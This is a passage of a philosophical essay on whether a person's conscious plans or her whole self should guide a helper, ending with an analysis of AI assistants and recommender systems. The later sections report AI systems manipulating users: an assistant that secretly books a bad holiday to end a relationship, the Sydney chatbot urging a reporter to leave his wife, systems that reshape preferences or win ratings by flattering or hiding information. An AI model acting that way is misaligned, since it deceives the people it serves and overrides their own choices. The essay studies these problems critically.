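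The distinction also causes trouble for the whole-person view. If a drug has made someone's wanting too sensitive, he may pursue the drug as resourcefully as any optimiser while neither enjoying it nor approving of wanting it. A whole-person theorist who says that he wants the drug is only describing him. If she adds that getting it would be good by his own standards, she has to explain which standards she means.

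### Why causes don't confer authority

Strengthening people's intentions and having them make if-then plans changes what they do, so the conscious mind isn't only a press office explaining decisions made elsewhere. But stronger intentions change behaviour less than they should if the conscious planner were in charge, and people go on making trained mistakes after they've learned the new rules. The evidence for unconscious processes is strongest for adjusting effort or making familiar things more attractive, and weakest for the claim that they can set new goals. We'd therefore expect the student's evening to depend partly on the plan she made at noon and partly on how strongly her phone attracts her when she sits down.

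Suppose future experiments showed that a woman's conscious intentions explain exactly 30 percent of how she spends her evenings. It wouldn't follow that her intentions deserve 30 percent of the say. If she started taking a drug that made her impulsive, the figure might fall to 10 percent, but she wouldn't have lost two-thirds of her claim to decide what happens to her. She might reasonably ask her friends to pay more attention to what she had said before she took it.

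A clearer example is a paralysed person who can communicate only by moving her eyes. Her intention to turn off the television has no effect unless somebody helps her. She still wants it off, and her wishes matter as much as they did when she could reach the switch. A helper is useful to her because her wishes can't produce the result by themselves.

Once a helper has decided what he is trying to serve, the experiments can still change what he should do. If he wants to give people what they enjoy, he shouldn't assume that the man pressing the lever enjoys the morphine. If he wants to carry out their considered plans, he has a practical reason to suggest an if-then plan for studying rather than lecture them again on its importance. But he can't learn from these experiments whether enjoyment matters more than plans.

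## Whether the conscious self has settled values

A helper who wants to carry out a person's considered plans has to find out what she wants, which can be hard even when she is calm and cooperative. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug, then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups faced the same choice, because every student would leave with either a mug or money. But the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12, and the sellers at $7.12.

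People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, and the sellers were thinking about losing a mug. This explains why the two figures differ, but not which one is right. Both came from people thinking consciously about a simple question, so anyone who trusts the conscious self has to say which answer to trust.

### A rational agent in a shell

Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and count those choices as her real preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the idea to defend "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Their standard example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent.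 The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argued that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information, makes errors in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. Economists reason as if such an agent existed, though they don't believe it literally does. Scott Alexander's naive theory of the student has much the same structure, with a planner who wants to study and a mind that gets in her way.

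Nobody has explained how the inner agent forms its preferences. Psychologists can explain both prices for the mug by what the students were attending to, and calling one price an error adds nothing to the explanation. Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking, but we can't assume that reflective thinking could rank every pair of options by itself. It evolved later, and Kahneman describes it as helping when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

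Infante and colleagues illustrate this with a customer called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he'd enjoy it. If he concludes that fruit is better, he'll take the fruit wherever it is. But the facts may not determine how much enjoyment is worth a given loss of health. In that case he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on how the food is laid out.

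Someone could insist that a truly rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be strange to say Joe had held that ranking all along.

This argument doesn't apply to every mistake. If several companies sell the same electricity and someone picks an expensive tariff because she can't follow the pricing, she has plainly made an error. She wants to pay less, and it's possible to calculate which tariff costs less. There's no similar calculation for choosing between cake and fruit, or between an evening of contract law and an evening on Reddit.

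### Joe at the mirror

Hausman agreed that people have no rational agent inside them, but denied that his view required one. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought this was enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and that Joe would therefore prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

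Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), replied by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks life's small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. In the cafeteria, with cake in front of him, he decides this is an occasion for pleasure. Later, at the mirror and not hungry, he looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted, in the cafeteria, having to eat the cheaper fruit. To call the cake a mistake, we have to assume that Joe's judgement at the mirror, rather than in the cafeteria, reflects his true preferences.

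One economist suggested asking Joe which situation best represents his true self. Infante and colleagues replied that his answer might also depend on where we asked him.

Their story is realistic in one respect, because people's present state does affect what they choose for later. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even though the snack would arrive at the same time. The student may be making the same sort of choice at noon when she plans to study tonight.

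However, Infante and colleagues show only that Joe's regrets could be evenly balanced, and in real life they might not be. If he regretted the cake at the mirror, on the bus and over breakfast the next day, but regretted the fruit only while he was looking at a cake, we'd have some reason to think that the fruit suited him better. We could collect this evidence about Joe without supposing that he contained a perfect reasoner, but we would still have to decide that his regrets on the bus counted for as much as his regrets at the counter.

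### Making attitudes fit together

The philosopher Lukas Beck has defended preference purification by appealing to whether Joe's attitudes fit together. If Joe intends to stay healthy, and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to him, then rationality requires him to intend to choose fruit. Beck defines Joe's purified preferences as those he would have if his attitudes met all such requirements but otherwise stayed as close as possible to his actual ones. Joe could meet the requirements by luck, or because a friend pointed out a conflict between his attitudes, so the definition doesn't depend on how he reasons.

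This removes the need for an inner agent, but it allows more than one answer. Joe could resolve the conflict by dropping either his intention to eat cake or his intention to stay healthy. Beck replies that giving up on health would probably clash with many of Joe's other attitudes. If two solutions are still equally close, Beck would choose between them using outside evidence, such as the fact that health is usually good for people.

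The student's attitudes conflict in the same way. She intends to get a law degree, believes she has to read the chapter tonight, and intends to browse. Giving up browsing is the smaller change if she has taken out a loan, moved to a new city and told her friends she'll be a lawyer. If she enrolled last week and already has doubts, giving up the degree might not change much more. On Beck's account, her purified preferences may belong only to a more consistent version of her. He can accept this because he treats preferences as evidence of what is good for someone and doesn't think satisfying them is what makes her life go well. But then his account doesn't show that her conscious self already has settled values for a helper to discover.

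Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, goes further than Beck and argues that a person is better off when her informed preferences are satisfied. These are the ones she can form from accurate information and considered judgement. They needn't be perfectly informed or consistent, so she can have them without SuperReasoner's abilities. He agrees with Beck that we can check whether preferences meet these conditions without knowing what mental process produced them.

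Fumagalli also argues that a person's inconsistent valuations often still give us a useful range. Suppose one student's valuation of the mug moved between $3.12 and $7.12, depending on how we asked. We could still say that the mug was worth more than $3 and less than $8 to her, and only the prices in between would be unclear. He borrows a stricter rule from the economist Douglas Bernheim, which says that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

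These methods work well when a person's answers vary within narrow limits. The student sometimes chooses studying over Reddit and sometimes the reverse, so Bernheim's rule doesn't rank them unless we can show that some of her choices were based on mistaken information. But she knows what is in the textbook and what is on Reddit, so the rule is least helpful for the choice that she and her helper most want to settle.

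### Defending a choice one never made

So far the defenders have assumed that people have the preferences they explain. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested this in 2005 with a card trick. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which woman was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, in three of the 15 trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. Participants missed 87 percent of these swaps at the time, and still hadn't detected 70 percent after the experiment ended.

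Many participants explained why they had picked a face they had in fact rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others described features of the face they had chosen, although they were holding the other photograph. Failing to notice that one has been given the wrong option is called choice blindness.

Few people have deep convictions about which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar experiment with a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. They used another magic trick to reverse some of each person's answers, then asked about them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of two. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

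This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people's approval shows what they really want, because if the student sincerely defends whichever answer she believes she gave, she is partly responding to the piece of paper. It also counts against Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts of which desires are a person's own, since both accounts rely on what people approve of or value on reflection.

Accepting a changed answer as her own doesn't show that a participant has no moral views. She may trust the answers marked on her form more than her memory, as most people would, and assume she had a good reason for them. Nearly a third of participants in the moral survey noticed both changes, so some of their answers were harder to replace.

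*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found further signs of this in Argentina. People were less confident in answers the researchers had changed than in their real answers, even when they didn't notice the change. Confidence and level of agreement also helped to distinguish opinions that were easy to manipulate from those that were very hard to manipulate. Changing people's answers didn't affect how they intended to vote, whereas researchers in Sweden had found that it could. Apparently people still registered their original opinion in some way while they defended the opposite one. But that fits the whole-person view at least as well, because they couldn't report the more accurate record of what they thought.

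Choosing can also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like options more after picking them and less after rejecting them. So a helper who asks the student to choose between law and carpentry may partly create the preference he is trying to discover.

### The order of the questions

Pollsters can change people's answers by changing the order of the questions. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Stuart Armstrong describes a survey of Americans from around 1950. When the survey first asked whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, 36 percent agreed, and 66 percent then agreed that American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union. When it asked about the American journalists first, 90 percent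 agreed, and 73 percent then agreed to the same freedom for communist journalists in the United States.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 percent of people would have answered the question about communists differently depending on the order of the questions. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just demanded access for American reporters find it hard to refuse the same to communist reporters, and those who have just refused it to communist reporters feel less entitled to demand it for Americans. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* calls this kind of result an assimilation effect, because answers to neighbouring questions become more alike, as opposed to a contrast effect, where they become more different.

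The order of questions doesn't always affect people's answers. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and the order made no difference. But Stark, in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, looked for two classic order effects among 25,640 people in 12 countries, according to the University of Mannheim's *New publication in Sociological Methods and Research*. The strength of the evenhandedness effect varied with national culture. Education made no difference to either effect, so we can't dismiss them as confusion among people unused to thinking about such questions.

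Armstrong concludes that many people's values on such issues are underdetermined. A few respondents may have had firm views about press freedom or national security, but most had some attachment to both, and the first question brought one of the two to mind. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one.

Kaj Sotala replied that such opinions are only strategies for getting something else. Someone might want above all to seem fair and loyal to the people around her. The first question she is asked affects which opinion would achieve that, but not the desire itself. Researchers could test this by varying who she thinks will see her answers. If she is trying to seem fair, the order of the questions should matter less when she is sure that nobody will connect the answers with her. If she simply hadn't made up her mind, privacy should make little difference. But privacy might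 also make little difference if she wants to seem fair to herself.

Stark also found strong evidence that changing how pollsters ask a question may change how many people agree with it, without changing how people's answers relate to other facts about them. This suggests that people bring something fairly steady to a survey, but it could be Armstrong's loose attachments as easily as Sotala's hidden aims.

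Sotala's account is worse for the conscious-self view than Armstrong's. If Armstrong is right, the student's conscious values are incomplete, but she can still report the firm ones. If Sotala is right, her conscious opinions change, and whatever stays the same is mostly something she can't report. But Sotala thinks these deeper values may be even vaguer and more changeable than the conscious ones.

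### Theories fitted to reactions

Moral philosophers work hard to make their conscious values consistent, so their values might be more settled than other people's. But their method depends heavily on reactions they don't consciously choose. Suppose a philosopher believes the best future is the one with the greatest total happiness. Ten billion people with a happiness of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a happiness of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so her theory ranks their world higher. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people give up the theory when they hear it. She might switch to average happiness, until someone points out that adding people in slightly milder agony to a world where everyone is in agony would raise the average.

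The commenter on Alexander's 2011 argument who described people revising their principles this way concluded that the unconscious knows our ethics better than the conscious mind, and that the conscious mind is only guessing. In *Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt similarly argued that moral reasoning is rarely the direct cause of a moral judgement. He stressed that he was describing how people judge, not recommending it, because people sometimes do serious harm by following their moral intuitions.

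The commenter's argument is strongest when a person drops a theory because of a gut reaction and can't say what was wrong with the theory. But conscious reasoning can also change gut reactions. Someone who concludes that animal suffering matters may at first have to remind herself of this at every meal, and a few years later feel disgusted by a steak. An experimenter who met her then would see an instant reaction followed by reasons, and could easily conclude that her reasoning had played no part in producing the disgust.

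People also sometimes keep the theory and reject the reaction, as Alexander did with his preference for the photogenic American. Scientists do something similar when they fit a line to scattered measurements and discard one as an error. A fitted line can be a better guide than any single measurement, so conscious principles could be worth following even if they began as guesses about unconscious reactions. Armstrong worries that logic doesn't determine whether philosophers should give up the theory or the reaction. Two people can accept the same argument about total happiness, and one will drop the theory while the other accepts the crowded world. He thinks even professional philosophers' positions depend partly on accident.

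### Where people find the true self

The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied how people decide which side of a divided person is her true self. People were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. They judged this by their own values, so observers with different morals could disagree about who somebody really was. It didn't matter much whether the good behaviour came from the person's beliefs or her feelings.

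That last result is a problem for both main views. People should have favoured beliefs if they intuitively identified the true self with conscious judgement, or feelings if they thought it lay in deeper, less deliberate impulses. Instead, they seem to have favoured whichever of the two they agreed with.

Huckleberry Finn's admirers may be doing the same. Almost every modern reader thinks that helping Jim is right, so they naturally see the real Huck in his reluctance to turn Jim in. A slaveholder might have seen the real Huck in his conscience, and the reluctance as a moment of weakness. We may find Alexander's example of closing a door eighty-two times persuasive partly because we see no value in closing it. Fewer people would want to attribute the urge to his basal ganglia if it were an unexplained urge to visit lonely neighbours.

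These findings mean that a strong feeling about which part of the student is really her may reflect what we think of law degrees more than anything about her. They don't prove that nobody has a true self. The same bias can also affect how she judges herself, though it matters less if she uses her own values to decide which of her desires to side with.

### Values over the years

On the whole, people give similar accounts of their values from one year to the next, which we might not expect if conscious values were as loose as the experiments suggest. Psychologists often measure values with questionnaires developed by Shalom Schwartz, which ask how much people care about things like security, achievement, tradition and helping others. When researchers test the same adults again years later, people who cared about tradition more than most usually still do. Their values can still shift as they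 get older or after a large change such as moving to another country.

This is good evidence against the idea that people make up all their values on the spot, but it is limited because researchers usually measure stability by whether people keep their rank relative to one another. If everyone came to care less about achievement by the same amount, that measure would show no change.

The questionnaires also ask the same questions in the same way each time, often in similar surroundings. If the students had been asked about the mugs every year for a decade, those selling might have asked for about $7 each time, and those choosing might have said about $3. Both groups' answers would look stable, but we still wouldn't know what a mug was worth to them.

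The values on the questionnaires are also much more general than most decisions. Joe could sincerely say for twenty years that health and pleasure both matter a lot to him without settling how much cake to eat. The student may have cared about achievement and friendship since she was fifteen. Her helper could rely on that when she considers a job that would take her away from all her friends, but it wouldn't help him decide what to do at ten o'clock tonight.

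### Second thoughts

The best reply for the conscious-self view is that most of these experiments test quick reports, such as answering a pollster or explaining a photograph, whereas Watson was interested in what someone would say when calm and honest with herself. Such considered judgements might be much steadier.

There is some evidence for this. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people made intransitive, or circular, choices, which GARP rules out. When they realised this, they were willing to revise their choices, which suggests that they saw the inconsistency as a mistake by their own standards. The Argentine participants were less confident in altered answers, which also suggests that people can sometimes tell their firmer opinions from their weaker ones when asked how sure they are.

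The statistician Leonard Savage described his response to a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which he had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. At first he preferred Gamble 1, which guarantees $500,000, and Gamble 4, which offers a much larger prize than Gamble 3 but a slightly smaller chance of winning. He changed his mind after rewriting the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

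| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so only the first 11 tickets can matter. On those tickets, the first pair offers exactly the same choice as the second. If u is the value he puts on a prize, then according to expected utility theory, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

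$$0.11\,u(\$500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(\$2{,}500{,}000) + 0.01\,u(\$0),$$

and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means the reverse. Savage decided that he had made an error and switched to Gamble 3, although he admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers.

Savage's second thoughts seem better than his first, but he had an unusual reason to reach them, because his first choices had violated his own theory. Another person could look at the same table and value certainty enough to keep her original choices and reject the theory. Savage could also have become consistent by keeping his preference for Gamble 4 and giving up his preference for Gamble 1. He saw on reflection that something had to change, but he couldn't work out from the table alone which preference to give up.

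The experiments on intransitive choices have the same limitation. They show that people want to be consistent, but a person who revises her choices on Monday might settle on a different consistent ranking on Thursday. To show that considered values are steadier, researchers would have to let the same people reflect at length on several occasions, in different moods and with the arguments in a different order, and check whether their conclusions agreed more closely than their quick answers.

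They would also have to decide what counts as proper reflection. Armstrong asks whether our drunken behaviour reveals our true values, and responds by asking whether we want it to. He points out that we'll probably be sober when we decide. One commenter mentioned a legend that the ancient Sumerians made important decisions twice, once drunk and once sober, and acted only if the two decisions matched.

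The student could do something similar without the alcohol. She could think carefully about her degree at noon and again at ten at night, when she is tired and would rather be browsing, and write down her conclusions each time. If she wanted to be a lawyer both times but disagreed with herself about how to spend the evening, her helper would have good reason to treat becoming a lawyer as a settled value and how she spends the evening as still open.

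## What an AI system would serve under each account

Suppose the student gets an AI assistant that can see her diary, messages and browsing. At noon she tells it she plans to study that night, and at ten she asks it for something funny to read. Whatever it does at ten, it will favour either her earlier plan or her new request.

### Three targets for an assistant

Jan Kulveit sketches a divided person in whom some procedure turns what her parts want into action. *The self-unalignment problem* discusses three things an assistant could align with in such a person. These partly overlap with Wei Dai's three candidates for whose preferences to extract, though Kulveit doesn't assume that one part secretly controls another.

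The assistant could serve the output of the procedure, which is whatever the person does or asks for. Kulveit imagines a man who asks for help being more productive at work. He also cares about his friends, his family, sport and art, and he would probably get more work done, at least for a while, if he stopped caring about them. A smart assistant might understand that he doesn't really want this, but would make him stop caring anyway if its only aim was to give him what he asked for. It might also work out how his parts produce his approval and change the balance between them so that he approves more.

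Serving this target doesn't always mean pandering to impulses, since the man made his request deliberately. An assistant can harm someone by following his plans too literally, as well as by indulging his cravings.

Alternatively, the assistant could learn what each part wants and find a better compromise than the person reaches by herself. In Kulveit's example, a woman asks for a nice place to go on holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, and that she would prefer someone less selfish. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke the fight that will end the relationship. The assistant may be right about her fear, but her parts had settled on a holiday, and it replaced their compromise with its own without telling her.

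The third target is the whole system. The assistant learns everything about her, including her parts, her beliefs and how she reaches decisions, and this copy of her then gets more time and computing power to think. Kulveit suggests that large language models do something like this by default. But some parts may be easier to represent than others, or may grow faster with extra computing power. The student can put her wish for a degree into one sentence, but what she gets from late-night conversations with strangers is harder to describe. If the copy captured the first better than the second, more thinking could widen the gap, and the outcome would depend more on how the assistant learned than on what she originally wanted.

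Kulveit cites a theorem by Andrew Critch that poses a problem for a fair bargain between the parts. It concerns machines that serve several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is efficient, meaning that no party could do better without another doing worse, then over time it must give priority to whichever party best predicts what the machine will observe. If the student's noon part keeps predicting that she will study tonight, and her evening part keeps correctly predicting that she won't, the machine will gradually give priority to the evening part, a result Kulveit calls somewhat cruel.

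Asking which of her desires she approves of doesn't settle the matter either. He expects there are many, perhaps infinitely many, ways to make a person's desires fit with her desires about them. He is more sympathetic to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But he considers it a list of good qualities that nobody knows how to turn into code.

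A famous AI failure looks different depending on whether the system should serve the whole person or the conscious self. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay with her, but he had also gone looking for a shocking story, and Kulveit points out that Sydney gave him one.

### Potato chips and salad

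Many online services already serve the first target, because they show people more of whatever keeps them there. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, though the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

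Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having two systems. The impulsive one reacts only to the item in front of it, while the reflective one looks ahead and decides whether to visit the site at all. Suppose the student is reading threads, and each one she still wants is worth $\bar v$ on average to her reflective system. The time a thread takes would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each thread, there's a probability q that her reflective system wants another. There's also a probability p that the thread hooks her impulsive system, and she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. They call p the content's moreishness.

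Her visit has two phases. In the first, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) threads on average, she gains $\bar v - W$ from each. Then her reflective system has had enough, but she can't leave until a thread fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) threads on average, and each costs her W. Her expected welfare S and the expected number of threads T are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

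If the first expression is negative, her reflective system sees this coming and she doesn't visit, so both figures are zero.

Let $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. These are the results if the site can change only how moreish its threads are.

| Moreishness (p) | Threads read | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A site that has only the middle column to go on will keep making its threads more moreish, on the assumption that she likes them more and more, until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this situation the level of moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user with no welfare. This happens even though the site in their model is designed to make her happy, because it treats what she does as what she wants.

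But moreishness isn't always bad. If the most gripping threads are also better, so that $\bar v$ rises from 3 to 3 + p, her welfare increases until p is about 0.55 and then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content is worse for her than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her reflective interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a series of long instructional videos where one short one would have done.

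Threads that hook the student have a positive value for her impulsive system, but the formula doesn't count that value towards S. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the reflective system's preferences as her actual ones. A whole-person theorist could add the impulsive system's value, and the student's welfare might then fall more slowly or not at all. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the site can't settle whether to include that value by collecting more of her clicks.

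But her quitting is a problem for a whole-person theorist who points only to how long she stays. If every thread gave her what she wanted, it's odd that she deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who announce they are leaving a platform are often its heaviest users. A whole-person theorist can count quitting as one more choice, but must then admit that time spent on a site is a poor measure of what people want from it.

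The site could also ask her how long she meant to stay. If she says five threads but usually reads nine, the extra four imply that p is 0.8. The site shouldn't just minimise her unwanted threads, because it could do that by keeping her from visiting at all.

### Asking people about their tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people say they want with what an engagement algorithm shows them. Around that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked,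 for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

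This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' worry about political tweets, but not about tweets in general. If the algorithm had mostly been showing people tweets they read on impulse but didn't value, they should have rated its tweets below the unranked ones overall, but they didn't.

Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of about 20. The resulting timeline was happier and less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

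Scott Alexander sided with the conscious mind partly because he thought it was fairer than the unconscious. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ranking posts by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. In the Twitter study, ranking by stated preference instead showed people more from their own political side, so they may favour it deliberately. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, readers saw much less hostility and no increase in tweets from their own side. This seems a good idea, but the preference for less hostile tweets was the researchers', not the readers'.

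The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and choosing ten tweets from 20 is a very small version of what a platform does. Ticking "yes" beside a tweet doesn't require deep reflection, so the audit compares people's engagement with their quick opinions. Both may differ from what they would say after thinking about it.

### When the assistant can change what people want

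A ranking algorithm that shows someone angry tweets may make him angrier, and he may then want more such tweets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes decision problems where this can happen. In the usual problem, an AI system chooses actions that change the situation, and one fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes his beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change θ. The same action may score differently under different states of mind, so designers have to decide which state's scores to add up.

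In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state he hates this and scores it at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further theory at 100. The two Bobs also disagree about what the system should do if he changes back. No policy is best by both Bobs' standards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. They don't sort them by theories of the self, but two of them match the main views fairly well. If $s_t$ is the situation at step t, $a_t$ is what the system does and H is the number of steps, these two are

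$$\text{real-time reward: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \text{privileged reward: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Real-time reward fits the whole-person view, because it scores each moment by the state the person is in at that moment. It does for an AI system roughly what U(x; s) did for the student. Privileged reward fits the version of the conscious-self view that trusts the reflecting planner, because it treats one state of mind, θ*, as correct and judges everything by it, including what the person does in other states. Carroll and colleagues give coherent extrapolated volition as an example.

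Someone who identifies the conscious self with the subject of experience might well prefer real-time reward, since the person at each moment is the one who feels it. So the two main views don't always differ on what an AI should do. The larger disagreement is between people who would judge each moment by its own standards and people who would judge the whole evening from one point of view.

Real-time reward gives the system a reason to convert Bob. The system loses 100 points on the first conspiracy theory, regains them on the second, and is ahead from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can permanently move a person from one state of mind to another, and the second state allows a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to using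 this objective.

By the student's own scores, her best option is studying (10) when she is completely fresh and Reddit (13) when she is completely exhausted. An assistant that maximised the total of these scores would therefore keep her exhausted and browsing Reddit.

A whole-person theorist can answer that her scores only rank the options within one state, so a 13 when she's exhausted needn't be better than a 10 when she's rested. I think this is right, but then the assistant can't add up her scores over a week, and it has to learn some other way whether she'd rather be rested. She could tell it, since people do have preferences about which states to be in, as the compulsions showed.

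Privileged reward avoids this only if somebody chooses θ* well. In another example, adapted by Carroll and colleagues from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. If θ* is his ambition, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he now scores every day of it at −10. Another of the eight objectives, which uses the state he started in, has the same result. That objective can also preserve people's mistakes. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a patient's first session might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

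People who judge at the end know how things turned out, but an assistant that serves their final judgement can do anything to a person as long as he approves afterwards, as Bob the conspiracy theorist would. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

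Making the system short-sighted doesn't remove the problem either. A system that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to spend months reshaping someone's politics, but it has a strong incentive to show her clickbait, which a more far-sighted system would avoid because it makes people distrust the site.

### Do people stand by it afterwards?

How often assistants lead people to do things they later reject is partly an empirical question. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. By values they mean deep principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. The student's urge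 at ten o'clock wouldn't count as one of her values under this definition, so they have already taken a side, as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

Claude itself classified the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three.

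People asked the assistant what they should do, whether they were in the wrong, or exactly what to write to a boyfriend, usually without the assistant pushing them. They often seemed to send its messages word for word. Some came back and said they had instantly regretted sending them, or "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was below average where there were signs that someone had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations highly.

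The researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Most people who sent the assistant's message and were glad they did would not have counted. The ratings therefore support the conscious-self view less than they first seem to, though it does predict that people like being told what to do and regret it once they see the results. False beliefs could be identified without any regret, for instance when someone acted on a conspiracy theory, and in those cases approval did not fall. The study shows that some people feel betrayed by their own deference, but not what proportion of those who defer feel this way.

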